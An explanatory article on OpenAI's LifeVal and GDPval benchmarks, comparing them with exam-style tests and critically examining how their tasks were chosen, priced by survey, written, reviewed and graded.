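# LifeVal, GDPval and other benchmarks of how useful AI is in daily life and work

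## What LifeVal, GDPval and academic exams each test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Because every model gets the same tasks and is scored the same way, a difference in scores should reflect a difference between the models. Companies publish benchmark results when they release a model, and they also run benchmarks privately to decide what to work on next.

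Most well-known AI benchmarks are exam-like tests of knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has built two that test whether a model can do something a person needs done. GDPval, from September 2025, covers paid work, and LifeVal, from November 2026, covers private life, from finding childcare to filling in government forms.

### Academic benchmarks and saturation

An academic benchmark is a set of exam-like questions with known correct answers. A program or a second model checks the tested model's answers against the key, and the score is the percentage correct.

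The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. Its 2,500 questions cover subjects from classics to chemistry, and specialists wrote them to be hard even for other specialists. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take a mathematician weeks, but even these have definite answers, such as numbers, that a program can check.

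Tests of this kind are easy to repeat and leave little room for argument about a grade, but they become less useful as models improve. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's September 2026 report "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!". By September 2026 the figure was 98 percent. OpenAI's release page *GPT-6 Astra* describes this as saturation, which means that the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems, so each is worth about two points, and the next strong model can improve on 98 percent by at most that much. The result is a real achievement in mathematics, but anyone who wants to rank the strongest models now needs another test.

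### GDPval: work products from 44 occupations

OpenAI announced GDPval on 25 September 2025, in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*. The name refers to gross domestic product because the tasks come from occupations in the industries that contribute most to US GDP. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, which range from pharmacists and lawyers to film editors and shipping clerks.

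Each GDPval task requires a finished work product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that the tasks take an expert an average of seven hours. Some come with dozens of reference files.

A legal brief has no answer key, so OpenAI had people from the same occupation compare unlabeled deliverables from a model and a human expert and say which was better. The main result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's deliverable. Some published win rates also count ties, which can make them considerably higher.

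OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the main results come from that subset. It also built an automated grader, an AI model that scores other models' attempts, as a cheaper but rougher substitute for the experts. An attempt, called a "rollout" or a "sample" in the papers, is one complete run of a model on one task.

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that win rates don't hit a ceiling the way exam scores do. Once models beat the human experts nearly every time, a stronger model's work can replace the experts' work as the baseline. Models could still be ranked this way, but the score would no longer show how their work compares with the professional work an employer can buy today.

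### LifeVal: errands for one particular person

OpenAI announced LifeVal on a web page on 2 November 2026. The paper, *LifeVal*, by Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026), is dated 5 November. Four of its ten authors (Elizabeth Proehl, Phoebe Thacker, Amelia Glaese and Tejal Patwardhan) also co-wrote the GDPval paper, and its acknowledgements list eight other members of the GDPval team. The LifeVal team removed everything related to work from its list of human activities, reasoning that GDPval already covered it.

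The remaining activities became 169 tasks in areas such as caregiving, health, education, household administration, personal finance, shopping and government services. OpenAI chose among activities largely by willingness to pay, meaning the most a person says they would pay for a year's help from a perfect digital assistant. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (박, 2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, lists some of the examples OpenAI has shown, including an application for food assistance in Texas, a house search in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, and tickets for a show in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

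GDPval tasks require the model to produce a document or a file, while LifeVal tasks require it to carry out the errand itself. For LifeVal, the model therefore has to work as an agent, which is an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing or filling in forms, as well as answering. It acts in a simulated environment, a copy of websites, accounts or apps in which a model can act without real effects. OpenAI calls this a "reinforcement learning environment", after the training method that uses such copies. The model acts for a particular person, and each task includes personal context, meaning the conversations, memories, files and notes about that person that the model is given. Much of this context comes from the real ChatGPT history of the person who wrote the task, after OpenAI had removed identifying details.

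The same person also writes a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points, and an automated grader uses it to mark each attempt. A model attempts each task several times, and its score for the task is the average percentage of points it earns. For example, two attempts that earn 60 and 100 percent of the points give a score of 80 percent. OpenAI calls the mean of all 169 task scores, weighted equally, the average reward. GPT-6 Astra's average reward is 80.6 percent, which is not the share of errands it finished, because an attempt can earn part of the points.

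Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model computes before it answers or acts, also affects results on both benchmarks. The same model generally does better at a higher setting, but costs more to run.

### Why OpenAI wanted such a test

OpenAI's first reason for creating LifeVal, according to the announcement 박 quotes in Korean, was that academic tests measure knowledge, while it wanted to measure how far AI can help people with decisions and daily responsibilities. A year earlier, OpenAI had made a similar argument about work, saying that exams and coding contests fall short of what many people do in their jobs. GDPval's first results lend this some support. The top model, Claude Opus 4.1 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, stood out for document formatting and slide layout, which matter to clients but would earn no marks on an exam with an answer key.

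Other benchmarks moved away from exams before LifeVal did. OpenAI describes GDPval as the latest step in a progression that began with MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and continued with SWE-Bench, in which models fix software bugs, and SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs with real prices attached. Yang and colleagues compare LifeVal with earlier tests of agents on websites and desktop computers, and with tests of whether a model remembers a user's preferences. They say LifeVal is new in combining real conversation histories, tasks that require a browser and a computer, and rubrics written by the people whose histories are used.

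OpenAI's other reason is that usage data is an incomplete measure of how useful AI can be. OpenAI has studied such data, and *How people are using ChatGPT*, from September 2025, was by its own description the largest study of consumer use to date. Yang and colleagues point out that adoption often lags behind what models can do, and that usage figures leave out the tasks that nobody thinks to request. A parent who does not know that an agent can submit an enrolment form will never ask for it, so the logs will contain no such request. Patwardhan and colleagues had already made a similar argument from history for GDPval, noting that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so figures on adoption and growth arrive late.

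This is a good argument for measuring ability directly. But the lag still partly affects LifeVal, because its list of activities starts from surveys of how people spent their time in past years. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the list may therefore miss newer tasks.

박 reports that, according to OpenAI, the company had also used LifeVal for a year to track its own models and choose improvements before the public heard of the benchmark.

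### One need in three forms

Suppose two working parents have just moved to a new town and need a nursery place for their three-year-old. OpenAI's published LifeVal examples include a similar errand, but the details below, the exam question and the office assignment are invented for illustration.

An exam might turn the need into a question like this one. One nursery charges $310 a week for 50 weeks a year, and another charges $1,250 a month for twelve months, plus a $200 registration fee. Which costs less over a year, and by how much? The second does, by $300. A question in Humanity's Last Exam would be far harder, perhaps on a fine point of developmental psychology, but it would also be a set question with a known answer. A correct answer shows that the model can do the sum or knows the fact, and anyone with the answer key can check it in seconds. But whoever wrote the nursery question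 had already found the two nurseries, looked up their fees and decided that cost was what mattered. Those steps are most of the work for the family, and a model that is bad at them could still get full marks.

GDPval's occupations include child, family and school social workers, so a task could be to compare nurseries for a family. The model would receive notes from an interview with the family and a spreadsheet of twelve licensed nurseries, with fees, opening hours, inspection results and vacancies, and would have to write a two-page comparison that recommends three of them. An experienced social worker would write one too, and other social workers would compare the two without knowing which was which. The model would probably lose if it recommended a nursery with no free places, and might lose if it left its recommendation to the bottom of the second page, but the exam question could not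 reveal either mistake.

The assignment is still more neatly defined than the job. The model gets all the information it needs at the start and has one try, whereas a real social worker might ring the parents to ask whether they own a car. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they left out tasks that depend on communication between people or on access to personally identifiable information. The judges are professionals in the same field, who can assess whether the comparison is sound and well made but won't be sending a child to one of the nurseries. The task also ends when the document is finished, before the child has been enrolled anywhere.

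As a personal errand, the request can be a single line from the mother asking the model to find a nursery near the new house and sign the child up. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes the LifeVal version as both choosing and enrolling, and the model has to weigh location, budget, commute and the family's needs. Suppose the mother told ChatGPT in March that her shift starts at seven, and one of her files records the child's nut allergy. The model has to find both facts without being told where they are, rule out the nurseries that open at eight, fill in the form with the allergy on it, and send it.

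The automated grader then checks the rubric against the evidence, including a record of what changed in the simulated environment. If the model reports that it sent the form but no form arrived, it loses those points. This kind of failure, in which the model gives sensible advice but does not carry it out, cannot appear in an exam answer or in the social worker's document.

The rubric, however, reflects one parent's idea of the right nursery. Yang and colleagues argue that only someone with experience of a task knows which outcome is right for them in the long run, so they required writers to have done the task several times and lived with the results for over a year. That seems a reasonable way to choose who judges, but it doesn't make the judgement general. Another parent with the same budget might want a different nursery, and 169 tasks can include only a few such parents. The task is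 also simulated, so no real nursery reads the form. The writer knows from experience how her own choice turned out, but if the model picks a different nursery, nobody knows how that choice would have turned out.

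## Choosing tasks by wages or by willingness to pay

No benchmark can include every task that people do at work or at home, so OpenAI needed a rule for choosing them. For GDPval it used wages, since employers already pay for work. Nobody pays parents to find a nursery for their child, so for LifeVal OpenAI asked people how much they would pay for help with such tasks. Both rules treat money as a measure of importance, but wages are what employers actually pay, while the LifeVal figures are what people said they would pay for a product that does not exist.

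### How GDPval arrived at 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors of the US economy, including retail trade and government, that each accounted for more than 5 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2024. They then calculated total wages for 831 occupations from federal data on employment and pay, and assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most of its workers. From each sector they took the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This would give 45 occupations, but GDPval has 44. Because the ranking uses total wages, an occupation can qualify through high pay or a large number of workers, which helps explain why GDPval includes both lawyers and shipping clerks.

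The researchers used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each job, to decide which occupations were mainly digital. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classify every task as digital or not. Tasks that O\*NET rates as more relevant, important or frequent counted for more. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of the weighted total, and the rest were excluded regardless of pay. For example, a job that consists of writing reports, with a weight of 5, and inspecting buildings, with a weight of 3, qualifies because its digital share is 5 out of 8, or 62.5 percent. If inspections had a weight of 4, the share would be 56 percent and the job would be excluded.

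Patwardhan and colleagues checked this measure against an established way of classifying work. As expected, the digital share was higher in occupations with more non-routine thinking and lower in those with more routine and manual work. This supports the method overall, but GPT-4o could still have been wrong about a borderline occupation.

Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. That total includes pay for the non-digital parts of each job, which can be up to 40 percent by O\*NET's weights, and for conversations with colleagues and clients, which GDPval leaves out. It therefore measures the size of the sampled occupations, not how much paid work a model could do, even a model that won every comparison.

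Wages also don't affect how many tasks an occupation gets, since each has 30. The experts who wrote the tasks matched them to O\*NET's list to cover a broad range of each job. Other professionals then rated how representative each task was, and the average was 4.4 out of 5.

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each task a dollar value by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. At a median wage of $40 an hour, a six-hour task is worth $240. The values in the full set range from $8.53 to about $32,000, with a median of $147 and a mean of $391. The experts estimated the hours themselves, and reviewers checked their estimates. The researchers think the wages are probably too low for these experts, who have far more experience than the typical worker.

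A wage-based value measures what the time costs an employer, which can be very different from what the result is worth. If a lawyer spends two hours on a contract and finds a clause that would have cost the client $1 million, the method still counts only two hours of the lawyer's pay. But the method is based on real transactions, and anyone can look up the wages.

### Why time was a poor guide to private life

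Yang and colleagues drew LifeVal's list of activities outside work from the American Time Use Survey and the Multinational Time Use Study. The first, run by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, records how people spend a full day. The second makes similar diaries from 25 countries comparable. They removed work but kept job hunting, and merged activities that were nearly the same, such as medical care for adults and medical care for children.

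The paper dates the American data to 2024 when describing the method, but to 2021 when discussing its limits. The difference matters a little because ChatGPT came out between those years.

Yang and colleagues considered weighting each activity by the hours people spend on it, but rejected the idea. For someone who sleeps eight hours a night and spends five hours a year on a tax return, sleep would get nearly 600 times the weight, although the tax return is the only one of the two an assistant can do. Some of the most consequential tasks, such as choosing health insurance or getting preventive care, are also short or rare. Hours are a better guide at work, where multiplying them by wages gives at least a rough value, but most private tasks have no wage.

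### The question about a perfect assistant

OpenAI therefore surveyed people in the United States, asking them to imagine a "perfect digital superassistant" that gives perfect advice, carries out digital tasks where possible, knows their preferences and never makes a mistake. The assistant could file a tax return or explain how to fix a washing machine, but it could not do physical work. Respondents would have to pay for anything it bought.

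Each respondent saw a random selection of up to 30 activities. For each one, they gave the most they would have paid for this help over the whole of 2025, entering zero if they would have paid nothing. With 1,826 usable respondents and at least 148 activities, each activity received at most about 370 answers on average.

A few people give enormous answers in surveys like this, so Yang and colleagues capped the answers before taking the mean. For each activity, they lowered every answer above the 95th percentile (roughly the value that only the top 5 percent of answers exceed) to that percentile. Suppose 100 people value one activity, and 60 answer $0, 34 answer $20, four answer $100 and two answer $5,000. The ordinary mean is $110.80, and nearly all of it comes from the two $5,000 answers. The cap lowers those two answers to $100, which reduces the mean to $12.80.

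The cap also leaves an activity with no value if fewer than 5 percent of respondents would pay anything for it, however badly those few people need help. The 95th percentile is then zero, so the cap lowers every answer to zero. Time was rejected as a weight partly because it neglects rare but serious tasks. Willingness to pay corrects this for tasks such as taxes, which most adults deal with, but it may not for a need that arises in one household in thirty, unless that need falls inside a broader activity that more people would pay for.

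### From dollars to a number of tasks

The researchers set out to collect 800 tasks and divided them among the activities in proportion to their value, rounding down:

tasks for an activity = 800 × (value of the activity ÷ value of all activities), rounded down

Yang and colleagues put the total at $1,746 billion a year, so each task represents about $2.2 billion. An activity gets no task if it is worth less than that, which corresponds to an average survey answer of roughly $8 per person per year.

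Yang and colleagues group the activities into fourteen areas, seven of which are in the table below. The last column applies the formula to each area's total before rounding.

| Area | Average per respondent per year | US total per year | Tasks before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities and services | $1,812 | $505 billion | 231.4 |
| Caring for and helping others | $1,289 | $329 billion | 150.7 |
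| Education | $654 | $190 billion | 87.1 |
| Volunteer activities | $386 | $100 billion | 45.8 |
| Consumer purchases | $267 | $81 billion | 37.1 |
| Government services and civic obligations | $159 | $46 billion | 21.1 |
| Eating and drinking | $13 | $3 billion | 1.4 |

The actual targets are lower because the rounding applies to each activity within an area. An activity worth $4.3 billion works out to 1.97 tasks, which rounds down to one, the same as for an activity worth $2.2 billion. Across the whole list, rounding reduced the total from 800 tasks to 702, spread over 148 activities.

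The number of tasks an area gets therefore depends on how finely the time-use surveys divide it. Government services, worth $46 billion, would get 21 tasks if the surveys treated them as a single activity. If the surveys split them evenly into 23 activities, each would be worth $2 billion and the area would get no tasks.

Yang and colleagues list banking and buying a house under personal care, and job interviews under professional and personal care services, so the individual activities show what an area covers better than its heading does.

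The 702 tasks were a collection target. OpenAI's published scores cover only 169 tasks, weighted equally, so the scores do not reflect the proportions in the table.

### Whose answers are in the $1.7 trillion

Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that LifeVal covers tasks worth over $1.7 trillion a year to US consumers, and mention a representative sample of more than 3,800 people. To calculate that figure, they excluded 2,011 of the 3,837 people who completed the survey (52 percent) for failing at least one of five checks. The checks tested whether respondents understood what the assistant could do and whether they were paying attention.

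According to the Korean forum post *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, the announcement mentioned 3,995 respondents, 158 more than the paper. The extra people may have started the survey without finishing it.

Excluding people who misunderstood the question is sensible, since their answers would be about some other product. But OpenAI recruited participants to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and income, and losing half the sample can undo that match. People who pass five checks on an imaginary digital assistant probably have more education, or more experience with AI, than people who fail. Yang and colleagues do not report the make-up of the 1,826 who remained. The high failure rate also suggests that the idea of a perfect assistant was hard to grasp, and some who passed may have understood it only vaguely.

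It is also unclear how the researchers got from survey averages to national totals. For the larger areas, dividing the total by the average implies a population of anywhere from about 255 million for caring to just over 300 million for consumer purchases. The researchers must therefore have done more than multiply every average by the same population, but they do not give the formula.

### Adding up separate answers

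Adding up the averages for all areas, which come from different people, gives about $6,360 per person per year, or $530 a month. No respondent saw the full list, and the question about each activity set no limit on what they could offer in total. If both members of a couple living on $50,000 a year paid $6,360, they would spend about a quarter of their income before tax. Poorer respondents presumably gave lower figures, so such a couple may not have offered that much.

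Economists have long worried about sums like this in contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay for something that has no market price. They developed the method largely for public goods such as clean rivers. In *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test* (1989), John Hoehn and Alan Randall argued that a government that values many policies one at a time and adds up the results will tend to overstate their combined value.

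Part of the problem is that people can spend the same money only once. A man with $1,000 a year to spare who is asked about ten activities might honestly offer $300 for each, because he considers each one alone. His offers would add up to $3,000, but he could pay for only three of the activities. The other part is that one kind of help can make another less valuable. If the assistant already does his taxes, shopping and insurance forms, he has more free evenings and might pay less to have someone plan a holiday for him.

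Some of LifeVal's categories also overlap. Yang and colleagues list phone calls to household service providers separately from using home maintenance services, and comparison shopping separately from shopping. A respondent who wants a roof repaired could reasonably count the same help under both phone calls and home maintenance.

All of this suggests that $1.7 trillion overestimates what Americans would pay for the whole assistant, though the published data don't show by how much. One more question at the end of the survey, asking what respondents would pay for all the help together, would have provided a useful check.

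The choice of tasks depends more on each activity's share than on the total. If people overstated what they would pay for every activity by half, each would still get the same number of tasks. The shares would change if people overstated some areas more than others, which seems likely where the list divides an area into many entries. This may have happened with volunteering, which includes separate entries for computer use, teaching and phone calls, and has a total more than twice that of government services. People asked to price help with volunteering in general might well have offered less than the sum of those entries.

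Valuing tasks in dollars also favors people with more money, and better survey design would not fix this, because people can offer only what they can afford. Yang and colleagues point out that paperwork stops some eligible households from getting social benefits, and that easier forms could therefore do a lot of good. But the households that need those benefits have the least to spend on an assistant, so their need barely shows up in a survey of willingness to pay. GDPval has a similar bias, because an hour of well-paid work adds more to an occupation's total wages than an hour of badly paid work.

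### Comparing the answers with spending, wages and mood

Yang and colleagues tested their rankings against outside data. Where they could, they matched activities with a category of household spending, an occupation, and survey data on how people feel during the activity. For "using legal services", the matches included spending on legal fees and lawyers' wages.

The fit was moderate. The outside measures account for about 40 percent of the variation in the rankings (an R² of about 0.4).

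OpenAI's explanation is that willingness to pay is related to these measures but distinct from them. People may value help with managing their finances because of its long-run consequences, even if they spend little on it now. Wages depend on the supply of workers as well as on what customers want. Household spending mixes goods with services, while an assistant provides only a service. And people who dislike a task won't necessarily pay to avoid it.

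Each of these reasons is plausible, and a perfect match would have been suspicious, since it would have made the survey unnecessary. But noisy answers would also produce a moderate fit. If respondents guessed at prices for a product they had never used, their answers would still loosely track real spending. OpenAI could have asked the same people the same questions a month later, or offered some of them real help at a real price, to separate a real difference from noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that LifeVal rests on survey answers rather than on what people do over time.

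### Prices from one country

OpenAI took a list of activities with some international breadth from the Multinational Time Use Study, although most of the study's 25 countries are European and it doesn't include China or India. The prices all come from one survey, which Yang and colleagues describe as centred on the United States and conducted in English. They accept that it may under-represent tasks common elsewhere or in communities that survey panels reach poorly.

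Americans have to choose a health insurance plan, and most file their own tax returns, while in many countries the state handles much of both. A survey in one of those countries could rank these activities quite differently. 박, who wrote the Korean forum post, noticed the same American slant in the published examples, one of which asks the model to review answers for the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. He warned Korean developers that the announcement doesn't show that the scores would hold in Korean or with Korean public services.

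GDPval has a similar limit because it takes its sectors and wages from US statistics. Its bias may be easier to correct than LifeVal's, since many other countries publish comparable figures on jobs and pay. A French version of LifeVal would require repeating the survey in France.

### What people would accept to give up today's AI

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year in early 2026, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. Consumer surplus is the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

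They asked 1,908 users of AI tools whether they would give up all such tools for one month in return for a sum of money. Each person got a single offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and answered yes or no. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate what share of users would refuse at each price. The mean value is the area under that curve up to $500, which comes to $124.50 a month. They multiplied this by 115 million users and by 12 months:

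$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate is about a tenth of LifeVal's $1.7 trillion, but the two figures measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show how much of what people want from AI it already delivers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about tools that people already have, with all their faults, while OpenAI asked about an assistant that never makes a mistake. Their estimate covers only current users, but it includes AI at work, which almost half of their respondents use and LifeVal leaves out.

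They also measured willingness to accept, the least a person would take to give something up, instead of willingness to pay. A person with $200 in the bank can't pay $1,000 for an assistant but can refuse to give one up for less than $1,000. In surveys, people generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. That difference would tend to raise the $172 billion estimate, while the narrower population would lower it, so there is no simple way to convert one estimate into the other.

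The study does avoid LifeVal's problem with adding up separate uses. Respondents considered all their AI tools at once, so overlap between uses could not inflate the total. Saying yes or no to a definite offer is also easier than pricing an imaginary service. Fewer than 0.3 percent of respondents failed the study's explicit attention check, but that was one simple item, while LifeVal's respondents had to get five right.

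Brynjolfsson and colleagues still warn of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say in a survey and what they do when the money is real. They believe their total may also be too low, because 12 percent of users refused even the $500 offer and the method doesn't count any value above $500.

Their median user would give up AI for a month for about $11, so a minority who value it highly account for most of the $172 billion. LifeVal's answers could easily be skewed in the same way. In the invented example above, most people would pay nothing, yet the capped mean was $12.80, high enough for the activity to be given a task. Yang and colleagues publish no medians, so readers can't tell how much the typical American would pay for help with any of the 148 activities.

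### What people already ask ChatGPT

OpenAI has data on what people ask ChatGPT, so it could have avoided imaginary prices by choosing tasks in proportion to those requests. In its September 2025 study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI reported that most conversations concern everyday tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed users, with about 84 percent using AI to look for information, 55 percent for practical guidance and 54 percent for writing. They note that these three uses also account for more than three quarters of consumer messages in OpenAI's data.

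Weights based on usage would reflect what people do and draw on data from many countries, but they would produce a very different benchmark. Looking for information is a kind of request that could belong to any area of life, so someone would first have to work out whether each question was about, say, a child's school or a football score. The benchmark would also contain many questions and few complete errands.

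Counting messages has the same fault that Yang and colleagues found in counting hours. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says AI Will Help Handle Household Chores*, health questions made up more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages when the service had about 800 million weekly users. But in that count, a question about a mild cold weighs as much as one about which insurance plan will cover an operation. A survey of willingness to pay is at least meant to distinguish them.

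Choosing tasks from usage data would also leave the choice dependent on OpenAI, because the company collects and publishes the data. Aaron Chatterji, a co-author of the usage study, works at OpenAI, and PYMNTS mentions criticism that his research department has been selective and has published work that favours the company's technology.

Such data may be most useful as a check on the other methods. *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) describes figures that OpenAI released in October 2026 on how consumers use ChatGPT for 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can download the figures and see whether the work people bring to ChatGPT resembles the work that GDPval tests. Where the two differ, they would still have to find out whether GDPval had missed something useful or people had not yet tried using ChatGPT for that work. The figures cover only work, so researchers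 can't use them to check LifeVal's errands.

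## Writing a task and giving the model a person's context

OpenAI used the survey to decide how many tasks to collect for each activity. For both benchmarks, it looked for people with long experience of the subject to write the tasks.

### Who writes the tasks

GDPval's task writers needed at least four years in their occupation, and they averaged 14. Their CVs had to show recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Patwardhan and colleagues also put candidates through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The former employers they list are mostly large and well known, such as Goldman Sachs, Boeing and BBC News. This suggests the writers are skilled, but a task based on work at a national bank may not closely resemble the work in the same job at a small local firm.

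A CV doesn't show whether someone is good at tasks such as finding a nursery, so Yang and colleagues checked every task proposed for LifeVal against their rule about repeated experience and a year of living with the results. They asked for more information where they needed it. They recruited mainly from existing pools of people who write tasks on general subjects. For rarer activities, such as removing mold or adding a second small home to a property, they looked for writers through blogs and social media. OpenAI paid the writers as contractors and trained them in live online sessions.

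The requirement suits some errands better than others. Most adults deal with taxes every year, but few have bought several houses, and those who have are probably older and richer than average. Buying concert tickets has hardly any effects that last a year.

It also excludes beginners, who may need the most help. 凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), a Chinese news report on LifeVal, describes a request from a parent who wants a full-time nanny. The model has to pick three candidates from a set of CVs who know CPR and first aid, don't smoke and would work for $25 to $30 an hour. Someone who has hired nannies before knows to ask for these things. A first-time parent might ask only for "someone kind", and a good assistant would have to bring up first aid itself. Requests written by experienced people test that kind of help less than beginners' requests would.

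### The writer's own outcome as the standard

That rule is based on the idea that the writer knows the right outcome best. Yang and colleagues accept that the tasks are subjective but argue that enough context makes objective grading possible. Their example is the question "What should I have for dinner?", which they say has an objective answer once the model has information about the person's preferences and recent meals.

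The example shows how context helps but exaggerates how much. Suppose the person is allergic to shellfish, likes Thai food and has had pasta twice this week. Those facts rule out many dinners but still leave dozens. A rubric that lists the constraints would accept any of these, while one that names green curry would mark down good alternatives. The premise is therefore sounder when the task's writer can state what a good result must satisfy than when the writer just has a favorite.

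A year's experience also reveals some mistakes better than others. A parent will learn that the nursery closes too early, but a man who is happy with his health insurance won't learn from using it that a cheaper plan covered the same doctors. If his rubric gives points for the plan he chose, a model that finds the cheaper one loses those points even though its answer is better.

For some errands, the right answer doesn't depend on whether the person is satisfied. A tax return has to follow tax law, and a task writer who has claimed the wrong deduction for three years without hearing from the tax office may be confident that it's right. A reviewer who knows the subject could catch the error, so outside review matters more for these errands than the premise suggests.

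The writers were also ChatGPT users who agreed to share their data. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month gives it almost no personal context, unlike someone who discusses their children, health and finances with it. People with the most sensitive histories, such as debt or divorce, may be the least willing to share them. LifeVal therefore probably tests personal help on people whose histories are unusually suited to it.

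### The parts of one task

凤凰网 also describes a request from a person who was diagnosed with brain cancer 26 years ago and is changing doctors. They want a PDF that summarizes their health information and past appointments, along with questions for the next one. The table below divides this task into the parts a LifeVal task can have. The request is the published one, but the other details in the last column are invented to show what each part does.

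| Part | What it contains | Medical-history task |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What the writer wants done | Summarize my health history in a PDF for my new doctor and list questions to ask |
| Past conversations | The writer's ChatGPT history, except chats they archived or deleted | A chat from last winter about headaches after a change of medication |
| Memories | Short notes about the writer that ChatGPT has saved | The writer is allergic to penicillin |
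| Reference files | Documents supplied with the task | Scan reports and blood test results |
| Additional task context | Essential details that are not in the ChatGPT data, the files or on the web | The first hospital has closed, and its records are lost |
| Starting state | Data already in the simulated environment | An email with recent test results |
| Rubric | Criteria and the points for each | The summary includes the allergy (2 points); the questions mention the headaches (3 points) |

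For each criterion, the writer also recorded where a model would find the information needed to meet it. In the invented rubric, the allergy criterion would be labeled "memories" and the headache criterion "past conversations". With these labels, the researchers could later compare how well a model uses each source.

Unlike GDPval's experts, LifeVal's writers don't produce finished work for comparison, so they have to put everything they know about a good result into the rubric. An expert's report can be well organized in ways its author would struggle to list, but a response gets credit only for what the rubric's writer thought to include.

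The additional task context is the least lifelike part, because people rarely give an assistant a note with all the essential facts it would otherwise miss. More often they forget something, and the assistant has to ask or carry on without it. The note also identifies which facts matter, whereas a model reading years of old chats would have to work that out itself. The context still has a reasonable purpose, since a model can't know that a hospital has closed if nobody has told it and the web doesn't mention it.

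### Consent and de-identification

OpenAI de-identified the ChatGPT data, and the writers replaced identifying details in their tasks with made-up ones. The writers took part voluntarily and could withdraw at any time. They could also keep particular conversations out of the test by archiving or deleting them, since the model doesn't see those chats. This helps protect privacy, but it may remove some facts that a real assistant would have.

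Replacing details can damage a task if the replacements don't match. If a daughter is called Anna in the chats and Maria on the school form, the model might reasonably treat them as two children. An invented address has to fit the commute, the school district and the local nurseries, or the right answer will change.

Removing names also gives less protection to someone with an unusual life. Many people have changed doctors, but far fewer had brain cancer 26 years ago, so a town and an occupation might be enough to identify one of them.

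The chats can also contain other people's private information. One published task asks for help with meals for a parent diagnosed with diabetes. Yang and colleagues describe the writers' consent, but a parent whose illness comes up in a writer's chats also has an interest in how those chats are used.

### Three rounds of review

At least three people reviewed each LifeVal task. Another writer, who knew the subject if the task required it, checked that the task was accurate, realistic and complete. A trained lead reviewer then judged whether it was hard enough and whether a model could complete it with the information provided. A third reviewer gave final approval. Each GDPval task also had at least three human reviews, and five on average, and the experts revised the tasks between rounds.

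A model's LifeVal score does not estimate how well it would handle an ordinary day's requests, because the lead reviewer's two checks filter the tasks. The difficulty check removes easy errands, which should lower scores. The fairness check removes requests that leave out something essential. People often make such requests, so removing them should raise scores.

OpenAI also used models to check the tasks. One model attempted each task, and a second attributed any failures to the rubric, the prompt or context, the environment, or the first model. The second model then proposed corrections, which human reviewers could accept or reject.

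Having a model attempt a task is a sensible way to find a missing file or an impossible criterion, but it reveals only the problems that model runs into. If OpenAI used its own models, as seems likely, reviewers would have fixed wording that confused those models but might have left in wording that confuses a competitor's. This matters little for comparing one OpenAI model with the next, but it could matter if OpenAI ever tested other companies' models on the same tasks.

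### GDPval's full prompts and shorter ones

GDPval avoids most of these difficulties by leaving out personal context. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require personal data, communication between people, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge, meaning things people know from experience but rarely write down. For example, an accountant closing the month's books may know that one client always pays late and that one line in the firm's software is unreliable. In GDPval, the prompt or reference files have to include any such knowledge that matters to the task.

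Giving the model a fully specified task and the context it needs makes its work easier to compare fairly with an expert's, because a loss is more likely to be due to poor work than to a missing fact. It also removes part of the job, which is working out what the task involves.

To see how much the full prompts help, GDPval cut them to 42 percent of their original length, and the model's performance got worse.

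GDPval's main results therefore apply to carefully briefed work, and a manager who sends a model a hurried two-sentence brief should expect worse results. An expert given only the short version might also do worse, so the experiment doesn't show that experts handle a poor brief better than models do.

Shortening a prompt shows that the removed information matters, but the model can't find that information anywhere else. LifeVal could test something closer to daily life by moving a fact from the model's instructions into the person's old chats and checking whether the model still used it.

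### Removing and moving the personal context

Yang and colleagues ran the LifeVal tasks under four conditions, using the same model throughout and varying its reasoning effort:

- the complete task, as a baseline
- the task without past conversations and memories
- the task without the additional task context
- the task with facts from the additional context inserted into past conversations instead

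Removing the additional context lowered performance substantially at every level of reasoning effort, while removing the conversations and memories had a much smaller effect. Most of the personal information that affects the score therefore seems to come from notes written for the test. This is awkward for LifeVal, because real ChatGPT histories are a large part of what sets it apart from earlier benchmarks.

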